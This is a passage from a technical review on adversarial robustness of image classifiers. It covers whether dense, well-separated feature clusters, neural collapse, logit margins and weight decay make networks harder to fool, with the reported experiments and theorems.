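
Clusters show only where the network maps actual images in feature space. The boundary in pixel space depends on how the network maps the inputs between those images.

Take two images of different classes that are 10 units apart in pixel space. Suppose the network computes a single feature, which is 0 for image P and 10 for image Q, with the boundary at 5. The feature could rise from 0 to 10 in many ways along the line between the images:

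| Where the feature rises | Largest stretch | Distance from P to the boundary | Distance from Q to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole line | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Between 4 and 6 units from P | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Within 2 units of P | 5 | 1 | 9 |

The features of the two images are the same in every row, so any measure of density or separation gives the same result for all these networks. In the last row, though, the network is five times easier to fool on image P.

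The example also shows a drawback of pushing clusters apart. Training can move features but not images. If images P and Q are 10 units apart and their features are also 10 units apart, the network has to stretch distances by a factor of at least 1 somewhere between the images. If training pushes the features 50 units apart, that factor is at least 5. A wider gap helps only if the extra stretching happens far from the images, and the definition of a cluster doesn't require that.

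### Attacking networks with collapsed features

In neural collapse, the training features of each class shrink to a point and the class means spread out evenly. This gives the clearest test because it produces the densest and most evenly separated clusters possible. Papyan and colleagues, and later Han and colleagues, suggested that collapse helps a network resist attacks. But attackers disturb pixels, not features. The suggestion would be plausible if they disturbed the features directly, since a collapsed network assigns each image to the nearest class mean and the means are at the widest possible angles.

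Su and colleagues tested the suggestion by training a VGG network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 400 epochs, long enough for the training features to collapse, and repeated each experiment three times. They then attacked the training images using PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255. For comparison, they added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255.

The noise hardly affected the clusters. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, the clusters were no longer dense or evenly spaced. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attack changes each by at most 8/255, so its L2 norm is at most $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. The noise typically has the same L2 norm, so the attack's greater effect must come from its direction. These networks barely respond to small changes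 in most directions but greatly amplify changes in a few.

When Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked images by the class that the network now predicted, the features formed clusters again. The mean of each new cluster pointed in nearly the same direction as the original mean of the predicted class, although the lengths of the means varied. The attack had moved the features across the whole gap between classes, which Su and colleagues call *cluster leaping*. It could have left them somewhere between classes, because the attack is designed only to raise the loss for the correct class.

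They also ran a targeted version of the attack, which made the network classify every image of one class as the next class in a fixed order. This kept the groups the same size, so size differences could not distort the measurements. The attack succeeded on every image. The attacked groups were again evenly spaced in angle and close to the original class means, but more scattered and unequal in length. Experiments on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet led to the same conclusions.

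These results show that a wide gap between clusters does not by itself force large perturbations. The angles between classes were about as wide as geometry allows, and the clusters were very dense, yet a change of 3% of the pixel range was enough to move an input from one cluster to another. If weight decay only brought an ordinary network closer to this arrangement, it would not make the network robust to attacks of this size. The experiments don't exclude a smaller benefit, because Su and colleagues did not compare the adversarial distances of networks with different degrees of collapse.

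Earlier layers behaved differently. At each layer, Su and colleagues assigned images to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of ordinary networks, this method still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, on both training and test images, although the full network got all of them wrong. Attacked images were also about as well clustered in these layers as the originals. This fits the idea that the network amplifies a perturbation layer by layer until it is large enough to cross the gap in the last layers. The 40% probably overstates how robust the early layers are, since the attack targeted the full network's output rather than these simpler classifiers.

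### Clusters in robust networks

Su and colleagues repeated the measurements on networks adversarially trained until they classified every training image correctly, both before and after an attack. Neural collapse occurred in these networks too, with the original and attacked images each forming an evenly spaced set of clusters, and the two sets coincided. Attacked images were more spread out around their class means than the originals, but they no longer moved to another class.

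An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can therefore have nearly the same arrangement of training features but very different robustness, because their features move by different amounts when an attacker changes the pixels.

A robust network does not need perfect clusters either. *TRADES*, a variant of adversarial training, minimises the sum of the usual loss on the original images and a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. Su and colleagues trained networks with TRADES until both terms were close to zero. The spread within classes remained roughly ten times larger than with standard adversarial training, and the class means did not approach even spacing. Su and colleagues conclude that neural collapse isn't necessary for robustness. The classes still had to be distinguishable for the training loss to be so low,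 so the result doesn't show that a network can do without clusters altogether.

These results are for training images. On test images, adversarially trained networks were even further from collapse than ordinary ones. Their accuracy on attacked test images was below 40%, so many of those images ended up in the wrong cluster.

In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that their adversarially trained ResNet18 also differed from the ideal arrangement, with the centres of related classes closer together in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the animals formed one group and the vehicles another, much more clearly than in ordinary networks. Su and colleagues measured even spacing instead, perhaps because they trained for twice as long and continued until no training errors remained under attack. Bai and colleagues then added a penalty that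 pulls the outputs for related classes together, and they report that it improved robustness further. If wide gaps between all classes were the main source of robustness, this penalty should have reduced it.

They also trained two purely linear models on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.5% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial | 29.2% | 20.8% |

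Neither model is accurate, but the comparison is useful because both are linear in the pixels and differ only in how their flat boundaries pass between the same clusters of images. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack almost fivefold without changing the gaps between those clusters. Weight decay can also make a two-class linear classifier more accurate under attack without changing the gaps.

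### Robustness can rise while margins shrink

Wen and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training narrowed logit margins, the opposite of what we would expect if wide margins caused robustness. They trained ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with PGD attacks of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. As the training attack grew, the logit margins of test images concentrated more around zero. Accuracy on unaltered images fell because some images ended up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, but accuracy under attack rose.

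The networks achieved this by responding less to each perturbation. Wen and colleagues measured how much an attack could change the loss on a test image. For a perturbation of 4/255, the average changes were:

| Size of the attack in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.134 | 0.187 |
| 8/255 | 0.101 | 0.156 |
| 16/255 | 0.089 | 0.136 |

The feature-gap bound explains how margins and vulnerability can fall together. Suppose that training reduces an image's logit margin from 6 to 2 and the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference from 60 to 5. The guaranteed pixel-space distance to the boundary, which is the margin divided by the constant, then rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

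Wen and colleagues also suggest why the two go together. Test images of a cat and a dog differ in their pixels, by much more than an attacker would change them. They conjecture that the middle layers can't distinguish the changes an attacker makes from the changes that separate classes, so adversarial training reduces the response to both. In most layers, the singular values of the weight matrix became more alike as the training attack grew, so the layers stretched different directions more evenly. One would expect this if the networks were smoothing all directions and not just the ones an attacker would use.

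The study does not measure clusters directly. The smaller logit margins could be partly due to rescaling, although rescaling alone can't explain the fall in accuracy. The results don't conflict with the clusters that Su and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks, because neural collapse describes the shape of the arrangement of training features, not its size. Evenly spaced features can still have small logit margins.

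### Training for wider gaps

Several defences try to produce dense, well-separated clusters directly by changing the training loss. Mustafa and colleagues base their loss on the set of outputs that an attacker can reach from an image using perturbations up to size $\varepsilon$. The attacker's task is easier if the sets for images of different classes overlap. If every output in a set lies within a distance $\lambda$ of the set's centre, two sets cannot overlap when their centres are more than $2\lambda$ apart. They therefore train the network to keep the classes apart.

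The weak point of this argument is that $\lambda$ depends on how much the network stretches a perturbation, and training that pushes the centres apart can increase that stretching. If the centres are 5 units apart and $\lambda$ is 3, the sets may overlap. Multiplying the outputs by ten puts the centres 50 units apart, but it also raises $\lambda$ to 30, so any overlap remains. A loss that rewards separation therefore needs something else to control the stretching.

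Robust classifiers seem to need far more training examples than ordinary ones, and collecting images is expensive. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed packing the features of existing images more densely, so that each occupied region of feature space would contain enough examples to learn from. Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't encourage this, because the loss depends only on differences between logits and can keep falling as a feature moves outwards.

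Their alternative, the *Max-Mahalanobis center loss*, fixes one centre $\mu_c$ for each class before training starts, with the centres spread as far apart as possible for a given length. Training then minimises the squared distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Phi(x) - \mu_c\|^2$$

An older method, the *center loss*, uses the same squared distance but recomputes the centres during training. On its own, it would let all features and centres shrink to zero, so it has to be combined with cross-entropy. Fixed centres avoid this problem. Pang and colleagues tested their loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against PGD, attacks transferred from other networks, a gradient-free attack and an L2 attack. They also used *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They report that their loss significantly improved robustness under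 strong adaptive attacks, with accuracy on unaltered images close to that of ordinary training. The center loss did not give reliable robustness in their experiments.

Density in feature space has the same limitation as the width of the gap. Pang and colleagues define it by counting training features in a small region, but an attacker's inputs are not in the training set. The loss pulls the features of training images towards their centres but doesn't directly limit how far a perturbation can move an image's features.

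Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, did address that movement. Their loss makes each class compact and keeps it away from the boundaries, and a further term pulls the cluster of noisy images of a class towards the cluster of clean ones. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the noise level is the standard deviation of random Gaussian noise:

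| Training | No noise | Noise of 8/255 | Noise of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 87.7% | 64.9% |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.5% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Clean and noisy images with the new loss | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.2% |

At the highest noise level, the full method gained 26 points over ordinary training, but training on noisy images without any clustering loss gained 25. The clustering and alignment terms mainly restored accuracy on clean images. They helped more when images were damaged in a way not seen in training. On road photographs with 20 patches blacked out, accuracy was 94% with the new loss, 88% with training on clean and noisy images without it, and 90% with ordinary training.

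None of their experiments used adversarial attacks, so they don't show that the clusters resist a worst-case perturbation. Su and colleagues found that even the clusters of ordinary networks remain intact under random noise about as large as a successful attack, so good results under noise are weak evidence about adversarial distance.

Nguyen and colleagues also proved that separation in the last feature layer implies some separation in earlier layers. If at least a share $\tau$ of the images in each class have features inside their own class's sphere, and the spheres don't overlap, then in any earlier layer the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two classes, a measure of how distinguishable their distributions are, is at least $(2\tau - 1)^2/2$. For $\tau = 0.9$ this is 0.32, and the maximum possible divergence is about 0.69. The result holds because later layers cannot separate two classes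 that have the same distribution of features in an earlier layer. But the divergence ignores distance and reaches its maximum whenever two classes never overlap, however close they are, so the result doesn't show that a wide gap carries back towards the pixels.

A different type of regularizer is designed to keep the gap steady across layers instead of making it as wide as possible. For each layer, it adds up the similarities between the feature vectors of images from different classes, then penalises large changes in this total from one layer to the next. This keeps the network from abruptly stretching the region between two classes. In the reported CIFAR-10 experiments, the median perturbation needed to fool the network rose by 50%, with a slight loss of ordinary accuracy. The penalty also improved networks trained with PGD. These results support controlling the gap and the stretching together,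 and are evidence against simply maximising the gap.

More recent papers disagree about how best to arrange the classes. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for networks that classify 3D point clouds, places the class centres at equal angles to one another, as in neural collapse. *CCAR* (2026) argues against that arrangement because it spreads information about every class over all the feature dimensions. It instead gives the features a block structure, which is meant to leave nearly inactive regions that can absorb a perturbation.

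### When wide margins make attacks fail

A defence that widens margins can appear to work when it has only made the attack fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this happens with PGD. The attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels, which is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

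where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $y$ is the correct class. If the logit margin is very large, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so every term nearly vanishes. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still be enough. But a computer stores numbers with limited precision, and at some point it rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if the boundary is very close.

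Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 network by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the true robustness unchanged. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective. With smaller logits, the same attack worked much better and the measured robustness fell. Weight decay also shrinks logits, so PGD is less likely to fail this way on networks trained with it. A PGD test that compares networks with and without weight decay may therefore overstate the robustness of the network without it.

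Their solution is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the loss stays the same. Croce and Hein combined this loss with a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically, and added other attacks to form a standard test called *AutoAttack*. One of these attacks uses only the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't affect it.

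AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, and for 13 the gap was more than 10%. Several defences turned out to be broken. Adversarial training was one of the few approaches that attackers had not defeated.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences with attacks designed by hand for each one, even though the defences' designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein likewise present AutoAttack as a minimum test. The success Pang and colleagues reported against their own adaptive attacks is therefore not enough to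 establish that wider gaps made the network robust.

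## Can a network with small weights be fragile even when the classes are far apart?

Yes, this can happen at least in two-layer networks. Several groups have proved that training can produce a network that classifies new examples almost perfectly but fails under small perturbations, even though a far more robust network of the same type exists. In these results the classes are far apart in input space, not just in feature space, so there is plenty of room for a robust boundary. The robust network may also need much larger weights, in which case a penalty on weights favours the fragile one.

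### Small weights without a penalty

Most of this theory concerns training without weight decay, which still favours small weights. It applies to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying every weight and offset by a number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. For example, in a two-layer ReLU network with no offset in the last layer, doubling the weights and offsets multiplies the output by four.

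Suppose such a network has a single output $N_\theta(x)$, which is positive for class $y = +1$ and negative for class $y = -1$. Under the logistic loss, its weights keep growing once it classifies every training example correctly, but their proportions settle down. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, restate a theorem that Lyu and Li and Ji and Telgarsky established in 2020. It assumes training by gradient flow. If the training loss becomes low enough, the proportions of the weights $\theta$ approach those of a stationary point of the problem

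$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i$$

Solving this problem means finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A *stationary point* satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for a minimum but need not be the best solution.

Very weak weight decay leads to the same problem. Suppose a two-layer network whose squared weights add up to 1 has a smallest margin of 0.1. Scaling up its weights to reach a margin of 1 raises the sum of squares to 10, and reaching a margin of 20 raises it to 200. If another network's weights have different proportions that give a margin of 0.2 at the same starting sum, it needs only half as much. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the penalised loss is lowest at very large margins, where the ordinary loss is almost zero for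 both networks, so the network with the smaller sum of squares has the lower penalised loss. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the proportions of the best weights therefore approach those of the smallest weights that give a margin of 1.

### A margin in the output is not a distance in the input

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. In a ReLU network, the smallest weights may not do this, because how fast the output changes depends on which hidden units are active near the input.

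In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) describe a dataset of $d$ training points in $d$ dimensions. Each point lies on its own axis at a distance of $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, and half the points belong to each class. With $d = 10{,}000$, the first point is $(100, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and any two points are about 141 apart. We can compare two networks on this data, each with one hidden unit per training point. In both networks, the last layer adds the outputs of the units for the positive class and subtracts those for the negative class.

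- In the first network, the unit for example $j$ computes $\max(0.02\,x_j - 1,\, 0)$, where $x_j$ is the input's $j$-th coordinate.
- In the second network, it computes $\max(0.01\,x_j,\, 0)$.

Both networks output exactly 1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one, so their margins are identical. In the first network, the offset of −1 keeps each unit off until its coordinate passes 50. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 50 can change this network's predictions.

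The second network has no offsets, so even a slight increase in a coordinate switches on its unit. An attacker can take a positive example and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the negative class. Each change lowers the output by 0.0004, but together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a norm of 2.83, and halving each change is still enough to reach the boundary.

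The fragile network has much smaller weights. Making its first-layer weights ten times larger and its last-layer weights ten times smaller doesn't change what it computes, and it lowers the sum of squared weights to 200. For the robust network, the sum of squared weights and offsets is about 20,000, and no rescaling of this kind lowers it noticeably. Nearly all of that sum comes from the offsets and the last-layer weights needed to go with them. Even if the penalty ignored the offsets, it would be 400 for the robust network, twice as much as for the fragile one.

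### Proofs that training ends in a fragile network

Even if a fragile network with small weights exists, training may not find it. Vardi and colleagues therefore studied every stationary point of the smallest-weight problem for two-layer ReLU networks. They assumed that the $m$ training examples have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly orthogonal, and that each class contains at least a fraction $c$ of them. They proved that a single perturbation of size at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}/c$ changes the prediction on every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. Changing the predictions of a robust network like the first one above takes perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any initial weights from which training reaches zero loss.

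The theorem covers only training examples, and only when there are few of them, at most on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ if they point in random directions. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, using random inputs and labels. Perturbations much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$ still changed the predictions on all the examples at or near the smallest margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the number of hidden units between 100 and 8,000 made almost no difference.

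Frei and colleagues extended the theory to new examples and to data with real clusters. Their assumptions are:

- The inputs form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. All examples in a cluster have the same label, and each class contains at least a share $c$ of the clusters.
- Each cluster mean has length $\sqrt{d}$, and the Gaussian noise around it has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most 1 in each coordinate.
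- The means are nearly orthogonal, and there are not too many clusters for the dimension.
- The training set contains at least $k(\ln d)^2$ examples, which is enough to include every cluster.

Under these conditions, a two-layer ReLU network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies new examples correctly and withstands perturbations of size $\sqrt{d}/8$, with probability close to 1. A network at any stationary point of the smallest-weight problem is also accurate on new examples, but one fixed perturbation of size at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}/c$, added or subtracted according to the class, changes nearly all of its predictions. The difference in robustness between the first network and the trained one grows with the number of clusters.

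The proof starts from the first-order conditions. At a stationary point, the weight vector of each hidden unit $j$ is a weighted sum of training examples:

$$w_j = \sum_i a_i \, y_i \, v_j \, g_{ij} \, x_i$$

Here $v_j$ is the unit's last-layer weight, and $g_{ij}$ is 1 if the unit is active on example $i$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $a_i$ is never negative, and is positive only for examples with a margin of exactly 1.

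Each example in a positive cluster needs a margin of at least 1, but the other clusters contribute little to that margin because they are nearly orthogonal. The hidden units with positive last-layer weights must therefore have a substantial component in the cluster's direction. The same is true for negative clusters and units with negative last-layer weights. Frei and colleagues show that these components have similar total strength across clusters.

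An attacker can exploit all $k$ components at once by moving the example against the signed sum of the cluster means. The output on a typical example is of order 1, and a step of length $s$ in this direction changes it by at least order $c\,s\sqrt{k/d}$, so a step of order $\sqrt{d/k}/c$ is enough to change the prediction. The robust network avoids this because only one of its units is active near a typical example, so small movements towards the other clusters don't change its output.

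A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would be just as accurate as the trained network and far more robust. If $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$, two examples from the same cluster are a distance of order 1 apart, while different clusters are of order $\sqrt{d}$ apart. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore classifies new examples correctly and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. Training still produces a fragile network, even though the clusters are dense and widely separated in the input space, where the attacker operates.

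### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe the weights that cause this fragility. They found that each positive hidden unit points towards the average of all the positive cluster means instead of specialising in individual clusters, and each negative unit does the same with the negative means. The network behaves as if it had only two hidden units, one per class.

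Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$ and there are $k = 100$ clusters, 50 in each class, whose means are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt{d} = 100$. An input at the first positive mean has a coordinate of 100 along that mean's direction and 0 along the other 99. The averaging network compares the sum of the coordinates along the 50 positive means with the sum along the 50 negative means. For this input, those sums are 100 and 0 before any perturbation.

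An attacker lowers every positive coordinate by 1 and raises every negative coordinate by 1. The positive sum is now $99 - 49 = 50$, and the negative sum is also 50, so the input is on the boundary. This perturbation has a norm of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, which is $\sqrt{d/k}$. A nearest-mean classifier would compare the largest coordinate of each class, now 99 and 1, and classify the input correctly. Means of opposite classes are $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 141, apart, so the nearest-mean classifier's boundary is $\sqrt{d/2}$, or about 71, from each.

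Averaging is attractive under a weight penalty because one weight vector can serve 50 clusters. The table compares the averaging network with one that has a separate unit and an offset for each cluster. Both have a margin of 1 at every cluster mean, with weights divided between the layers as cheaply as possible:

| Network | Hidden units | Sum of squared weights and offsets | Distance from a mean to the boundary |
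|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2 | 0.28 | 10 |
| One unit per cluster | 100 | 200 | 50 |

This is consistent with the linear theory. The centroids of the two classes are 20 apart, so a flat boundary can be at most 10 from the cluster means on average. The averaging network reaches this limit, and strong weight decay pushes a linear classifier to the same boundary. Only a non-linear classifier can do better on these data, and its extra robustness comes from weights that the averaging network doesn't need.

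Li and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent produces feature averaging after a finite number of steps, whereas the earlier theorems assumed infinitely long training. Their proof requires small initial weights, a fixed last layer and a dimension of at least order $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. The example above has 100 clusters, so $k^{10}$ is $10^{20}$. It illustrates the mechanism but is far outside the theorem's range. In their experiments, averaging also appeared with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

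### What a real penalty changes

The theorems cover every stationary point of the smallest-weight problem, including the best solution, so the fragility isn't a result of training getting stuck at a poor one. They don't directly cover weight decay of a fixed strength, which stops the weights from growing indefinitely. With this weight decay, each hidden unit's weight vector is still a weighted sum of training examples at a stationary point of the penalised loss, but every example has some influence, whereas in the smallest-weight problem only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have any.

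A stronger penalty doesn't favour the robust network in the 100-cluster example. If all training examples lie at the cluster means, the averaging network can match any margin of the robust network with about one seven-hundredth of the penalty, so it has a lower penalised loss for every positive $\lambda$. This compares only two networks and doesn't show which one training would find, but it gives no reason to expect more weight decay to solve the problem.

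The theorem also requires strict conditions on the data. With exactly orthogonal means, $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, Frei and colleagues' assumption holds only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.0024. Each cluster then has a radius of about 0.24, compared with a distance of 141 between means. The theorem shows that wide gaps between classes aren't sufficient for robustness, but because photographs don't form clusters this tight, it provides little evidence of how often real networks fail for this reason.

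Weight decay does protect against a different kind of fragility. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, considered inputs that vary in only some directions. In the other $\ell$ of the $d$ directions, every training example is zero, so the loss never changes the first layer's weights. They keep their random initial values, and an attacker can use them. With $L_2$ regularization, these unused weights shrink by the same fraction at every step. After $T$ steps, the gradient of the output in the unused directions is, with high probability, at most

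$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,\ell}{d}}$$

where $p$ is the share of hidden units that are active on the input. If half the units are active and nearly all directions are unused, this gradient is between about 0.5 and 1 without weight decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the upper limit falls to about 0.007 after 50,000 steps.

This benefit resembles the way weight decay limits boundary tilting in a linear classifier. Weight decay can't prevent feature averaging, because attacks on an averaging network use the directions of the cluster means, which lie in the data's subspace. Melamed and colleagues saw a similar difference when they reduced the initial weights, which in their theory has the same effect as weight decay on directions the data don't occupy. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights increased the perturbation needed to fool the network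 outside the data's subspace but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

Weight decay could also speed up training when a bias towards small weights helps. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a ReLU network with two hidden units and one input, trained on one example at −1 and another at 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but after $t$ steps the remaining error is proportional to $1/\ln t$. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The error comes from an imbalance between the units' initial weights. Training never removes this imbalance, but it matters less as the weights grow. Adding weight decay to the paper's update rules would shrink the imbalance by a fixed fraction at every step, so the boundary would approach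 0 exponentially fast.

### Deeper networks and possible remedies

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the theory of small-weight bias, but not the proofs of fragility, to a broad class of networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including many common deep networks. Some experimental evidence suggests that depth alone doesn't help. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) trained networks on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer and a four-layer ReLU network both fell well short of the robustness that the data allow.

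One remedy is to train the network with a separate label for each cluster. Li and colleagues proved that the hidden units then align with individual clusters. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. The labels alone don't guarantee this robustness, since Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that predicts every cluster correctly. It also depends on gradient descent finding the robust solution, as it does in this case.

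They tested the idea with ResNet18 by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and the MNIST digits into odd and even. On both datasets, networks trained with all ten labels were more robust on the two-class task than networks trained with only two. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already use ten labels, and Su and colleagues reduced their accuracy to zero with small perturbations, so averaging across labelled classes can't fully explain the fragility. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks also combine many local, meaningful features into one that is useful for classification but easy to disturb.

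Another remedy changes the hidden units. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a *polynomial ReLU*:

$$\frac{\max(w\cdot x,\,0)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output times $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weight vector. In the 100-cluster example, a unit that points towards the average of 50 means has a cosine of only 0.14 with each of them. With $p = 3$, its output at each of those means is one-fiftieth of the ordinary ReLU output, while a unit that points at a single mean keeps its full output there. Averaging is therefore no longer an efficient way to classify the data.

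Min and Vidal conjectured that training would make polynomial ReLU units align with individual clusters, and proved it in a 2025 paper for $p > 2$, with a squared-error loss, tight clusters and small initial weights. The resulting classifier is almost as robust as possible, with a boundary nearly 71 from each mean in the example. The proof assumes that the initial weight vectors are clearly closer to some cluster means than to others. Random weights in high dimensions don't meet this condition, but training from them also worked in the paper's experiments.

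Min and Vidal trained networks to separate odd and even MNIST digits and found that those with larger $p$ were more accurate under L∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. These networks' hidden features were also spread over more directions than those of ordinary ReLU networks. Min and Vidal suggest that this weaker collapse of the features explains the extra robustness. If denser class clusters were the source of protection, one would expect weaker collapse to make the networks less robust.

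## Are networks trained with more weight decay harder to fool?

In small networks trained on handwritten digits, more weight decay can make attacks much less successful while only slightly reducing accuracy on unaltered images. On colour photographs, some experiments found small gains in robustness, while others found no effect or a loss. None produced a robust photograph classifier through weight decay alone.

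### Early tests

Szegedy and colleagues varied the decay strength only in their linear classifiers. They also trained two networks with two hidden layers, but gave both the same very weak decay, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ depending on the layer. Fooling these networks on every training image took average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel. The linear classifier with the weakest decay needed 0.062, although its test error was 7.4%, compared with about 1.6% for the two networks. Another classifier, built on features learned by reconstructing images, had a decay of $10^{-6}$ and needed a distortion of 0.086. These models differed in design as well as decay, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of weight decay.

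Goodfellow and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on a maxout network for MNIST because adversarial training resembles such a penalty in a linear model. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training got stuck at an error of more than 5% on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularization benefit.

This was weak evidence for dismissing weight penalties. Galloway and colleagues object in their 2018 paper that it was a single result from a single trial, with a penalty on the first layer only. The depth of the network was not stated, and it was unclear whether adversarial training was also used. The 5% figure is also a training error, so it shows that the penalty made the digits hard to learn but doesn't measure how well the penalised network resisted attacks. Even so, according to Galloway and colleagues, later papers generally repeated the early conclusion. Some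 also excluded weight decay because they required that a defence not seriously harm accuracy on unaltered images.

### Handwritten digits

Tanay and Griffin tested ordinary weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network that detects local patterns by sliding small sets of weights across an image. They trained one version on MNIST with $\lambda = 0.0001$ and another with $\lambda = 0.1$, with all other settings the same. The version with strong decay misclassified 1.2% of the test digits, compared with 1.6% for the other version. Its training and test errors ended up about equal, so it also overfitted less.

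They then attacked one image of each digit, trying to turn the 0 into a 1, the 1 into a 2, and so on. The attack continued past the decision boundary until the network gave the wrong digit a probability of about 0.95.

A confidence target like this can be unfair to the network with weak decay. Take the earlier two-class example, in which a network has a logit margin of 6 and a Lipschitz constant of 12, and halving its weights reduces these to 0.75 and 1.5. Suppose the logit difference falls at the maximum rate along the attacker's path, so that the boundary is 0.5 away in both cases. A probability of 0.95 for the wrong class needs a logit difference of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ in its favour:

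| | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to 95% confidence in the wrong class | 0.75 | 2.46 |

The second network appears more than three times as robust, but only because it is less confident about everything. Tanay and Griffin avoided this problem by adjusting each network's softmax temperature until its median confidence on the test images was 0.95. After this correction, attacks on the network with strong decay still needed perturbations with a larger L2 norm, and these perturbations looked more meaningful to people. However, the comparison used only ten images and two networks, so it illustrates the effect but does little to measure it.

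Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, provide much better numbers. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels and trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers, with and without batch normalization in one of those layers. The attack took 100 small gradient steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.1. They had scaled the pixels to have a standard deviation of 1, so this is roughly 3% of the range from black to white. They repeated the training with different random starting points and report these average accuracies:

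| Batch normalization | Weight decay λ | Unaltered digits | Digits under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| No | 0.01 | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Yes | 0 | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| Yes | 0.01 | 96.2% | 66.2% |

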